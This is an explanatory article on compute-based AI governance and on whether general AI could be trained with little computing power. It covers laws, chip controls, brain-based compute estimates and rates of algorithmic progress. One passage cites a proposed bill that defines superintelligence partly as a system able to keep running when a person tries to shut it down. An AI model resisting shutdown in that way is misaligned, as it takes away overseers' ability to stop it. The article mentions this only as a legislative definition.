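# Compute governance and the possibility of general AI from small-compute continual learners

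## What do rules based on computing power assume?

Compute governance is policy that steers artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking, limiting or allocating computing power ("compute"). It took shape in the early 2020s, when building the most capable AI systems took very large computations that only a few companies could afford. The European Union and New York have since put compute thresholds into law, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

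These policies assume that dangerous AI takes a great deal of hardware to build. The small-compute scenario is the hypothesis that this assumption will turn out to be false for general AI, meaning AI that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. In that scenario, a small team could train such a system on hardware that is easy to buy or rent.

### Training, inference and FLOP

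Most current AI consists of artificial neural networks. A neural network model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters step by step so that the model makes fewer errors. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question someone types.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the public internet. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Shorter rounds of training follow, including fine-tuning, which uses examples of particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. After release, the model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it.

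Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it takes to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

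*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through an example using Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week (604,800 seconds), which the field writes as 1.9e20 FLOP. A training run of 1e25 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 of these chips for ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely sustain their top speed.

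Nobody has settled what the total should include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because they say fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% and developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep measuring. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts all the computing that a developer uses to improve a model before releasing it. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and later material changes, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide. The difference between these totals is small for a model that gets nearly all its knowledge from one long training run, but much larger for a system that never stops training.

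A continual learner is a system of that kind. It keeps updating what it knows from experience, and its training has no end point. People learn this way. A new employee picks up the job while doing it and doesn't have to relearn everything from scratch when a procedure changes.

Sample efficiency describes how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. A player who becomes competent at a card game after ten rounds is more sample-efficient than one who needs ten thousand. This property is separate from continual learning, because a machine could go on learning for years and still learn very inefficiently. Training compute grows with the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of times the model goes over that data, so a learner that needs less data needs fewer operations, other things being equal. The small-compute scenario concerns systems that learn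 both continually and efficiently.

### Why compute became a policy lever

AI development requires data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and a government could in principle act on any of these to influence the result. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the most practical choice because the other technical inputs are intangible. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or an algorithm without depriving its owner of it, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time.

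Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of compute. It is detectable, since large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, meaning that a supplier or government can keep chips from a particular user. It is quantifiable, so a developer can report a figure and an outsider can check it. Its supply chain is also highly concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100.

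Rules based on computing power assume that what AI systems can do depends substantially on compute. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error on text it has not seen before. As compute, data and parameters grow together, the error falls fairly smoothly. Developers responded by building larger models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

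A model's practical abilities improve less smoothly with compute than its error does. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores rose well above chance only at around 2e22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored, since all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual improvement. Either way, training compute gives a regulator only a rough guide to a model's abilities.

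Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but still prefer it as a first filter, mainly because developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, while they can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold places legal duties mostly on wealthy companies rather than on universities and small firms.

That last advantage holds only if small projects are harmless. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from governance, to protect privacy and limit the burden on ordinary users. The dangerous low-compute systems they foresee are narrow ones, such as specialised military AI. They acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, the use of large neural networks, biases their analysis towards concluding that compute is important. Their case is strong for AI as companies have been building it, but it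 is of little use for judging a method that does not need scale.

Supporters of thresholds have considered that algorithmic progress, or improvement in methods, could weaken the link between compute and ability by lowering the compute needed for a given capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Heim and Koessler expect the resulting shift to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust the thresholds. But adjusting them periodically would be a poor response if general AI suddenly arrived at small scale.

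### Three families of policy

The most direct application of these ideas is the training-compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties, a presumption of risk or a ban applies. Such a threshold assumes that a model with dangerous general abilities will have taken more compute to train than the chosen amount. It also assumes that training is a distinct stage, and that someone can add up the compute it used before the system goes into use.

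*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the first assumption already fails at the frontier. Developers can make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by giving it tools and a persistent memory. Ansari compared threshold regimes in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none imposes obligations based on inference. This gap is real, but it is a narrower challenge than the small-compute scenario because long reasoning also requires chips. A developer who relies on it may escape a training threshold and still need a large data centre.

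Chip controls apply to hardware regardless of what it is used to train. They include export restrictions, licences for particular buyers and proposals to track where chips go. They are based on the assumption that a dangerous system needs so many specialised chips that governments can limit or monitor its development by limiting or monitoring large purchases.

The quantities now in dispute fit that assumption. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had shipped. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of Congress want to add further restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban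 selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

A third family of rules and agreements is aimed at a few large companies, the frontier developers, which train models at or near the largest scale. Statutes define the term more narrowly. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that such commitments can, over time, shape what courts and others regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Such an agreement assumes that few organisations can build dangerous AI and that everyone knows which ones they are.

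Some statutes add a revenue test to a compute threshold. Under the RAISE Act, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a basic report on a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also register with the state and publish a full safety framework. The revenue test spares small firms the heavier paperwork, which makes sense if the companies able to build powerful models also tend to be wealthy.

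### Thresholds and their legal status in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft or tampering. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting requirement at 1e26, but President Trump revoked it on returning to office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

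California has since adopted a different law, SB 53. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' news report *New York RAISE Act*. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 resembles both laws and adds an independent audit. Utah's legislature considered a bill with the same compute and revenue tests as New York's, but the bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

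Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to developers that train models using more than 1e26 operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, released an outline of the rewritten bill on 19 November that would let state laws survive if they are more protective. Lau and colleagues add that the rewritten bill may go forward without her Republican co-author.

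| Instrument | Who or what it covers | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 1e25 FLOP, presumed to pose systemic risk | In force | Ansari |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | In force since January 2026 | The Paypers |
| New York RAISE Act | Models above 1e26 operations; further duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | National Law Review |
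| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | The Paypers |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers training models above 1e26 operations | Bill, under revision | Broadband Breakfast |
| Utah HB 286 | Developers training models above 1e26 operations; heaviest duties from $500 million in revenue | Failed in 2026 | Broadband Breakfast |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Models above 1e26 operations, for reporting | Revoked | Ansari |

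The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules displace some of them. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, so the state laws still stand. In November the Justice Department announced a new body that takes over the task force's work and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains.

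The new Congress that meets in January 2027 may base regulation on something other than computing power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys bills including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose definition of superintelligence refers to what a system can do, such as speed up AI research or keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The law firm expects Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the presidency.

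Suppose a small team trains a general learner with 2e22 FLOP on ten H100 chips. This "reference run" uses one five-hundredth of the EU's threshold and one five-thousandth of New York's. GPT-3's arithmetic first rose above chance at about this amount of computing, so a new method would have to get much more out of each operation. If such a method exists, the assumption behind each family of policy is false. The effect of each would then depend on whether any threshold applied to the system, whether anyone could detect or withhold so few chips, and whether agreements among a few rich companies reached the people building it.

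## Why might general AI need only a small amount of computing power?

The 2e22 FLOP of the reference run comes from an argument by Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe. In 2025 he predicted that general AI will come from a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, and that training it will take about a thousandth of the computing that went into large language models in 2022. He counts an AI as general only if it could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

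### The brain as an existence proof

The argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less a single learning algorithm, which begins in a random state and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning from experience. He concedes that nobody knows how the algorithm works, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the six layers. But people do learn these things, so an algorithm that can learn them must exist.

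Someone who doubts that the cortex is so uniform can apply the same reasoning to the whole brain. Humans have about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain's starting design. That leaves little room for a complicated learning algorithm. Evolution also had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets, all with the same brain. Byrnes concludes that general intelligence has a fairly simple core.

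A simple algorithm can still require a lot of computing power, though. A few pages are enough to describe the main methods behind GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, but training it took about 2e25 FLOP. The genome limits how long the brain's "program" can be, but not how many operations the program performs.

Byrnes also contrasts learning from scratch with imitation. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but, in his view, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language will create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. In AI, Byrnes prefers the comparison to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.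 He expects a system that can reach human level this way to surpass it with little extra work.

AlphaZero is an awkward precedent for training with little compute. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, needed about 5 million games of Go, more than any human could play, according to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His colleague Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. Learning from scratch removes the need for human text but does not make a system sample-efficient. Byrnes's scenario requires a system that learns without human text and is also sample-efficient, and the brain is his only example of a general learner with both properties.

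### From neurons to operations

The case for a small training run therefore depends on estimates of how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. In his main method, he counted the signals passed between neurons. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 1e13 to 1e15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s in total.

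Carlsmith thought 1e15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s would be needed. He consulted more than 30 experts but warned that the figures are back-of-the-envelope calculations and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also left open how hard the software would be to create.

Byrnes settled on a figure towards the bottom of this range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argued for 1e14 synapses, each carrying about 0.1 signals a second, at one FLOP per signal. He called 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could program it directly instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to get the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes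 later added the example of a programmer who struggled to make a perfectly accurate Super Nintendo emulator run on a 3-gigahertz PC, although rougher emulators had worked well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. He guessed that programming the algorithm directly might reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 100, but said he had no justification for the number.

Other estimates are much higher. David Dalrymple, an expert Carlsmith consulted, suggested 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, or 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. At the start of 2023, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3e17 FLOP/s for a computer running human-level AI. Byrnes suspected that the forecasters were picturing a scaled-up language model.

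These figures are all for running a system. To estimate training compute, Cotra multiplied these rates by the length of a human upbringing. An adult of about 32 has lived for 1e9 seconds, so their brain has performed 1e24 FLOP at 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1e23 FLOP at Byrnes's 1e14 FLOP/s. Cotra named this the "lifetime anchor". It was one of six ways she tried to estimate the training compute for "transformative AI", meaning AI that could speed up world economic growth roughly tenfold. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains that all six treat the brain as a proof of concept but differ in what they count as its "training".

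| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | Training total (FLOP) | Multiple of the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 1e13 | 1e22 | 0.5 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 1e14 | 1e23 | 5 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" level | 1e15 | 1e24 | 50 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 1e17 | 1e26 | 5,000 |
| Cotra's median if the lifetime anchor is right | none assumed | about 1e27 | 50,000 |

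The reference run works out to 2e13 FLOP/s when spread over a lifetime, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range. This assumes the new algorithm would need somewhat less compute than Byrnes's upper bound.

Cotra's last figure is so high because she thought engineers would need about 1,000 times as much computing as a brain uses while growing up, even if the lifetime was the right thing to measure. Her reasons were that GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text and that human technology usually takes far more resources to make than its natural counterpart. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, 5% according to Byrnes's reply, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*.

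Byrnes answered that she had counted human inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted neurons into chip operations. On Byrnes's rough figures, a computer doing 1e15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, compared with 20 watts for a brain. His answer on this point is convincing, but his response on data is weaker. He argued that a brain-like algorithm would presumably need as little data as a brain does, however much GPT-3 needed. This follows only if someone finds such an algorithm, which he stated as an assumption of the post and didn't support with evidence.

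Cotra's other main objection was that companies could already afford a run of 1e24 FLOP, so if such a run were enough, someone would probably have built transformative AI by 2020. Byrnes replied that nobody can run an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. Finding it would take a new idea, and large budgets don't reliably produce ideas. He has since compared the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to prove despite a $1 million prize. Companies have gone well beyond 1e24 FLOP since Cotra wrote, but mostly to scale up neural networks, so those runs are little evidence of how much compute a different algorithm would need.

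Byrnes finds it harder to explain the ratio of training computing to running computing. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computing as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy put the same ratio at several hundred million for AI systems. If a new algorithm had that ratio and ran at 1e14 FLOP/s, training it would take around 1e30 FLOP, which no small team could manage. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes admitted that he had no great explanation for the difference beyond saying that different algorithms are different.

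### The reference run in full

A training run using one-thousandth of GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP would need 2e22 FLOP. At full speed, an H100 performs about 9.9e14 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that speed, ten H100s would perform about 4e15 operations per second and finish the run in 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

That is about 14,000 hours of chip time. If an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the run costs between $28,000 and $42,000. Older hardware would also work. Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight linked A100s for less than $10 an hour, and at $10 the same run would cost about $56,000. These estimates cover one successful run and exclude salaries and failed experiments. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes expected a project to need as few as one or two full-length runs, along with many smaller trials.

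Byrnes has also guessed that one consumer gaming GPU (graphics processing unit) could be enough to both train and run the system. This doesn't quite match his claim of 1,000 times less compute. His standard example is Nvidia's RTX 4090, which he rates at 8.3e13 FLOP/s. Running continuously at that speed, the card would take more than seven and a half years to perform 2e22 FLOP. Byrnes wrote in a footnote that training on a single card might take "many months". Eight months would allow only about 1.7e21 FLOP, more than 10,000 times less than GPT-4.

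A different way of counting operations could close the gap. A reader of the 2023 post pointed out that the card can reach as much as 1e15 operations a second on dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies large blocks of numbers together. At that rate it would complete the reference run in about eight months, though a brain-like algorithm might not be able to use the card this way. In the same footnote, Byrnes expected researchers to use at least ten H100s or so, which he considered still cheap, widely available and almost impossible to track. He expected training to take perhaps a couple of weeks. Ten H100s would perform about 5e21 FLOP in that time, so the reference run is fairly generous by his standards.

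To fit 32 years of experience into 58 days, the learner would also have to process it at about 200 times normal speed. That is possible with books, recorded video and simulations, and Byrnes expected these to supply nearly all the training, with a little real-world practice at the end. Several copies might also learn different things at once and pool the results. If the system had to learn mainly by handling objects and talking to people, adding more chips would not let a single learner finish training in two months.

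Byrnes's hardware estimates are for a mature technology. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC of the time could run human-level AI at human speed, where human-level meant doing science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. But he was asking about the hardware needed three years after the method had become widely known. The first version could be much less efficient. He doubted that it would need one of the world's largest clusters, because researchers try out most new ideas on small machines. A start-up or university group that found a much better algorithm might develop it on whatever hardware it had. That is plausible, but only if the early version also needs fairly little computing power.

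### Memory and the fit with today's chips

Besides performing enough operations per second, a computer must store what it has learned and retrieve it quickly. Carlsmith set both of these problems aside. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argued that a person knows far less than the number of synapses in the brain would suggest. He put the learned information in an adult brain at no more than about 100 billion bits, or 10 gigabytes, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He based this on a comparison with GPT-3, which he guessed could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and still hold 100 times as much about grammar, celebrities and insects as any person does. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up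 one gigabyte. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

Byrnes revised this estimate in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The books alone might take up three gigabytes or considerably more, so Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. He said the change had no strong effect on his conclusions, but it does weaken the claim about a single gaming card, which can't hold 100 gigabytes. The reference run still has enough memory, because ten H100s have 800 gigabytes in total.

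His other correction matters more for a continual learner. He had blurred the difference between the useful information in a brain and the storage capacity it needs for learning. A system that is still learning may have to keep track of a vast number of possible explanations, nearly all of them false, until the evidence favours a few. Similarly, developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. A continual learner can't discard the extra capacity after training because it never stops learning. Byrnes replied that this kind of bookkeeping probably accounts for less than 1% of the brain's signals, and that for the rest, a program could consult a compact copy of its main beliefs, so he left his probabilities unchanged.

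Jacob Cannell, who has written his own brain-based forecasts of AI, thought that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. As Byrnes understood him, a system that compresses its knowledge to save space has to do more computing to use it. Byrnes tested this by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He estimated that one pass through the model and back takes about 3e11 FLOP, while the language areas of the cortex use roughly ten times as many in the third of a second it takes to have a thought. If the two accomplish similar amounts of thinking, the brain's bulky storage isn't saving it any computation. That assumption is quite uncertain, because nobody has a good way to compare a human thought with one step of a language model.

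Readers of the post also questioned whether GPUs suit such an algorithm. GPUs are fastest on dense blocks of numbers, whereas only a small share of the brain's neurons fire at any moment. One reader calculated that slow memory access would raise the requirement to 100 RTX 4090s. Another, an engineer who works on AI chips, arrived at 960 A100s costing about $24 million, mainly to hold 68 terabytes of connection strengths. Both readers assumed that the chips would reproduce the brain's network connection by connection. Byrnes thought a programmer could replace whole groups of neurons with simple logical operations or lookup tables. He has said elsewhere that GPUs won't be the ideal chips for the new algorithm but should work well enough once people adapt the software.

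Nobody can tell whether the critics are right without knowing the algorithm. If they are, ten chips would be too few, although a well-funded start-up could still rent 1,000. The extra chips wouldn't necessarily add to the FLOP count, because a chip performs no operations while it waits for data from memory. A project could therefore need a hundred times the hardware of the reference run and report about the same training compute.

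### What evolution already paid for

Cotra suggested that evolution may have given babies an innate sense of faces, the structure of language and how objects behave. On this view, a lifetime of learning is only the last stage of a much longer training process, and the lifetime anchor leaves out nearly all of the computation involved.

Cotra also estimated how much computation evolution's search took. Nervous systems have existed for about 1e16 seconds, and she estimated that all the animals alive at a typical moment performed about 1e25 FLOP per second, for a total of about 1e41 FLOP. If researchers had to repeat even a tiny fraction of this search, they would need far more computing power than anyone has.

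Byrnes rejects the comparison. He likens the genome to source code, which people write, and the lifetime to training. In his view, evolution mostly tuned the network's layout and a set of adjustable settings, and a small team could find good values for these by trial and error. The size of the genome partly supports his view. Cotra cites a figure of 750 megabytes for a single copy, most of which can't be about the brain's learning algorithm, so babies can't inherit much detailed knowledge. But a short program can still be very hard to find, and decades of work on the brain and on machine learning haven't produced this one.

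Researchers are doing the search in another form, through years of study and thousands of small experiments in many laboratories. Nobody counts this work in the training compute of a single model, so the reference run's 2e22 FLOP is only what a team would need if it already knew what to run.

### What Sutton and Carmack add

Like Byrnes, Richard Sutton thinks that AI should learn from experience. Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, has argued for this for decades. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which he wrote with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, lays out steps towards agents that learn continually from ordinary experience, with no separate training phase. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver of Google DeepMind predicted that agents would overtake systems trained on human data by learning from the results of their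 own actions. Sutton's more recent OaK architecture (short for "options and knowledge") is a design for an agent that keeps forming its own concepts and uses them to plan.

These proposals describe a continual learner, but not necessarily one that needs little computing power. The Alberta Plan favours methods that make use of growing computing power. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation win in the long run. Someone could agree with him about continual learning and still expect the best agents to need a whole data centre.

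John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, is closer to Byrnes on the size of the team. He founded a small company, Keen Technologies, to work on general AI, and Sutton later began working with him. Carmack has said that the program for general AI may be only tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write. Like the argument from the genome, this claim about the program's length doesn't show how much computing power the program would use.

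### Starting from an open-weight model

A small team might not have to train from scratch. It could start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. Suppose a company uses 5e24 FLOP to train a language model and publishes its parameters. A small team then adds a method for continual learning and uses another 2e22 FLOP to teach the system to improve from experience. The team's share is 0.4% of the total computation.

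The open-weight route needs much weaker assumptions about efficiency. Nobody has to match the brain's ability to learn everything from one lifetime of data, because the model has already learned its general knowledge from text. But this route does assume that language models are a sound foundation and that continual learning is the main thing they lack. Byrnes disagrees, and expects that no additions will turn a language model into general AI.

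Even so, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he considered the related possibility that only a few closely watched companies could afford to train general AI. In that case, he wrote, its parameters would sooner or later leak, and many people could then afford to fine-tune it. If the parameters were published, those people would have them straight away.

The team would need enough memory for the model it started from. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on ten H100s, though further training takes more memory than running the model. A much larger model would need more chips, even if the team changed very little of it.

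The open-weight route also leaves governments something to regulate, because someone has to carry out the original 5e24 FLOP run, probably in a large data centre, and then decide whether to publish the model. In the reference run, the system learns everything from scratch on ten chips, so there is no earlier large run for a regulator to find.

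## How well does the evidence support that possibility?

The compute needed to train general AI could fall in two ways. Researchers could keep improving today's methods until a small training run achieves what once took an enormous one. Or somebody could discover a new kind of learning algorithm that needs little compute from the start, as Byrnes expects. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists both among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but treats new methods as more speculative.

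The evidence for steady improvement is much better than the evidence for a new algorithm, because researchers can compare hundreds of models whose training compute and test scores they know at least roughly. The case for a new algorithm relies on the example of the brain and on a few small experimental systems.

### Estimates of steady progress

Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

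The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this halving time as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and cites a halving time of nine months for image recognition.

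The high figure comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which used newer models and a simpler method. Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 by their average on ten benchmarks, or standard tests. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The median across score levels was a 16-fold reduction per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

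One pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba is consistent with this. Qwen3-30B-A3B used roughly a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, and did better. But Scher's method is very sensitive to individual models, and the yearly rates for single score levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. After weighing other evidence, he estimated a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

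A critic replied that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Newer models also reason for longer before answering, so they use more inference compute, which offsets some of the reduction in training compute. The critic still thought the estimate of threefold a year was too low.

Other estimates lie in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale and arrives at a central estimate of about 6 times a year. Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guessed 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Developers publish little about their training compute, and Ho's 2024 model assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at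 any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

Suppose a developer trains the first general AI with 5e26 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably already exceeded 1e26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Matching that system with the reference run's 2e22 FLOP would require training to become 25,000 times more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, this would take ln(25,000) ÷ ln(*r*) years.

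| Source of the rate | Improvement per year | Years from 5e26 to 2e22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 times | 9.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 4.4 |
| Scher, median | 16 times | 3.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | 2.5 |

This arithmetic doesn't predict when a small team could build general AI. It counts the years from when somebody first builds it with 5e26 FLOP, and nobody knows whether that much compute would be enough. It also assumes that a rate measured over a few years, on tests that existing models can pass, would hold for a 25,000-fold improvement in something no model can yet do.

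*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Hernandez and Brown could measure this only because AlexNet already existed. They suspected that efficiency often improves faster before anyone has achieved an ability than afterwards. If so, the published rates could be too low for an ability that is still out of reach, but nobody can check this until someone achieves it.

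Catching up is also easier because the leading model already exists. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT and took 3% of the compute used to train the original. Such estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the large model. Fast catch-up is therefore evidence that small teams could follow a large developer, but only weak evidence that they could get there first.

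Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar split between leading and following. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Better methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell from about 1.3e23 to 2.5e21 FLOP.

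That is already only an eighth of the reference run. But 15% is a low score, and a model had reached it by January 2023. Over the study period, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Small runs now match what large runs could do a few years earlier, but large runs have since moved far ahead.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

An improvement that saves a lot of compute in a large training run may save very little in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) while trying to explain an estimate from Ho's 2024 paper that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

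The researchers took a small modern language model, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 because some overlapped. That total includes the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM (long short-term memory), to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

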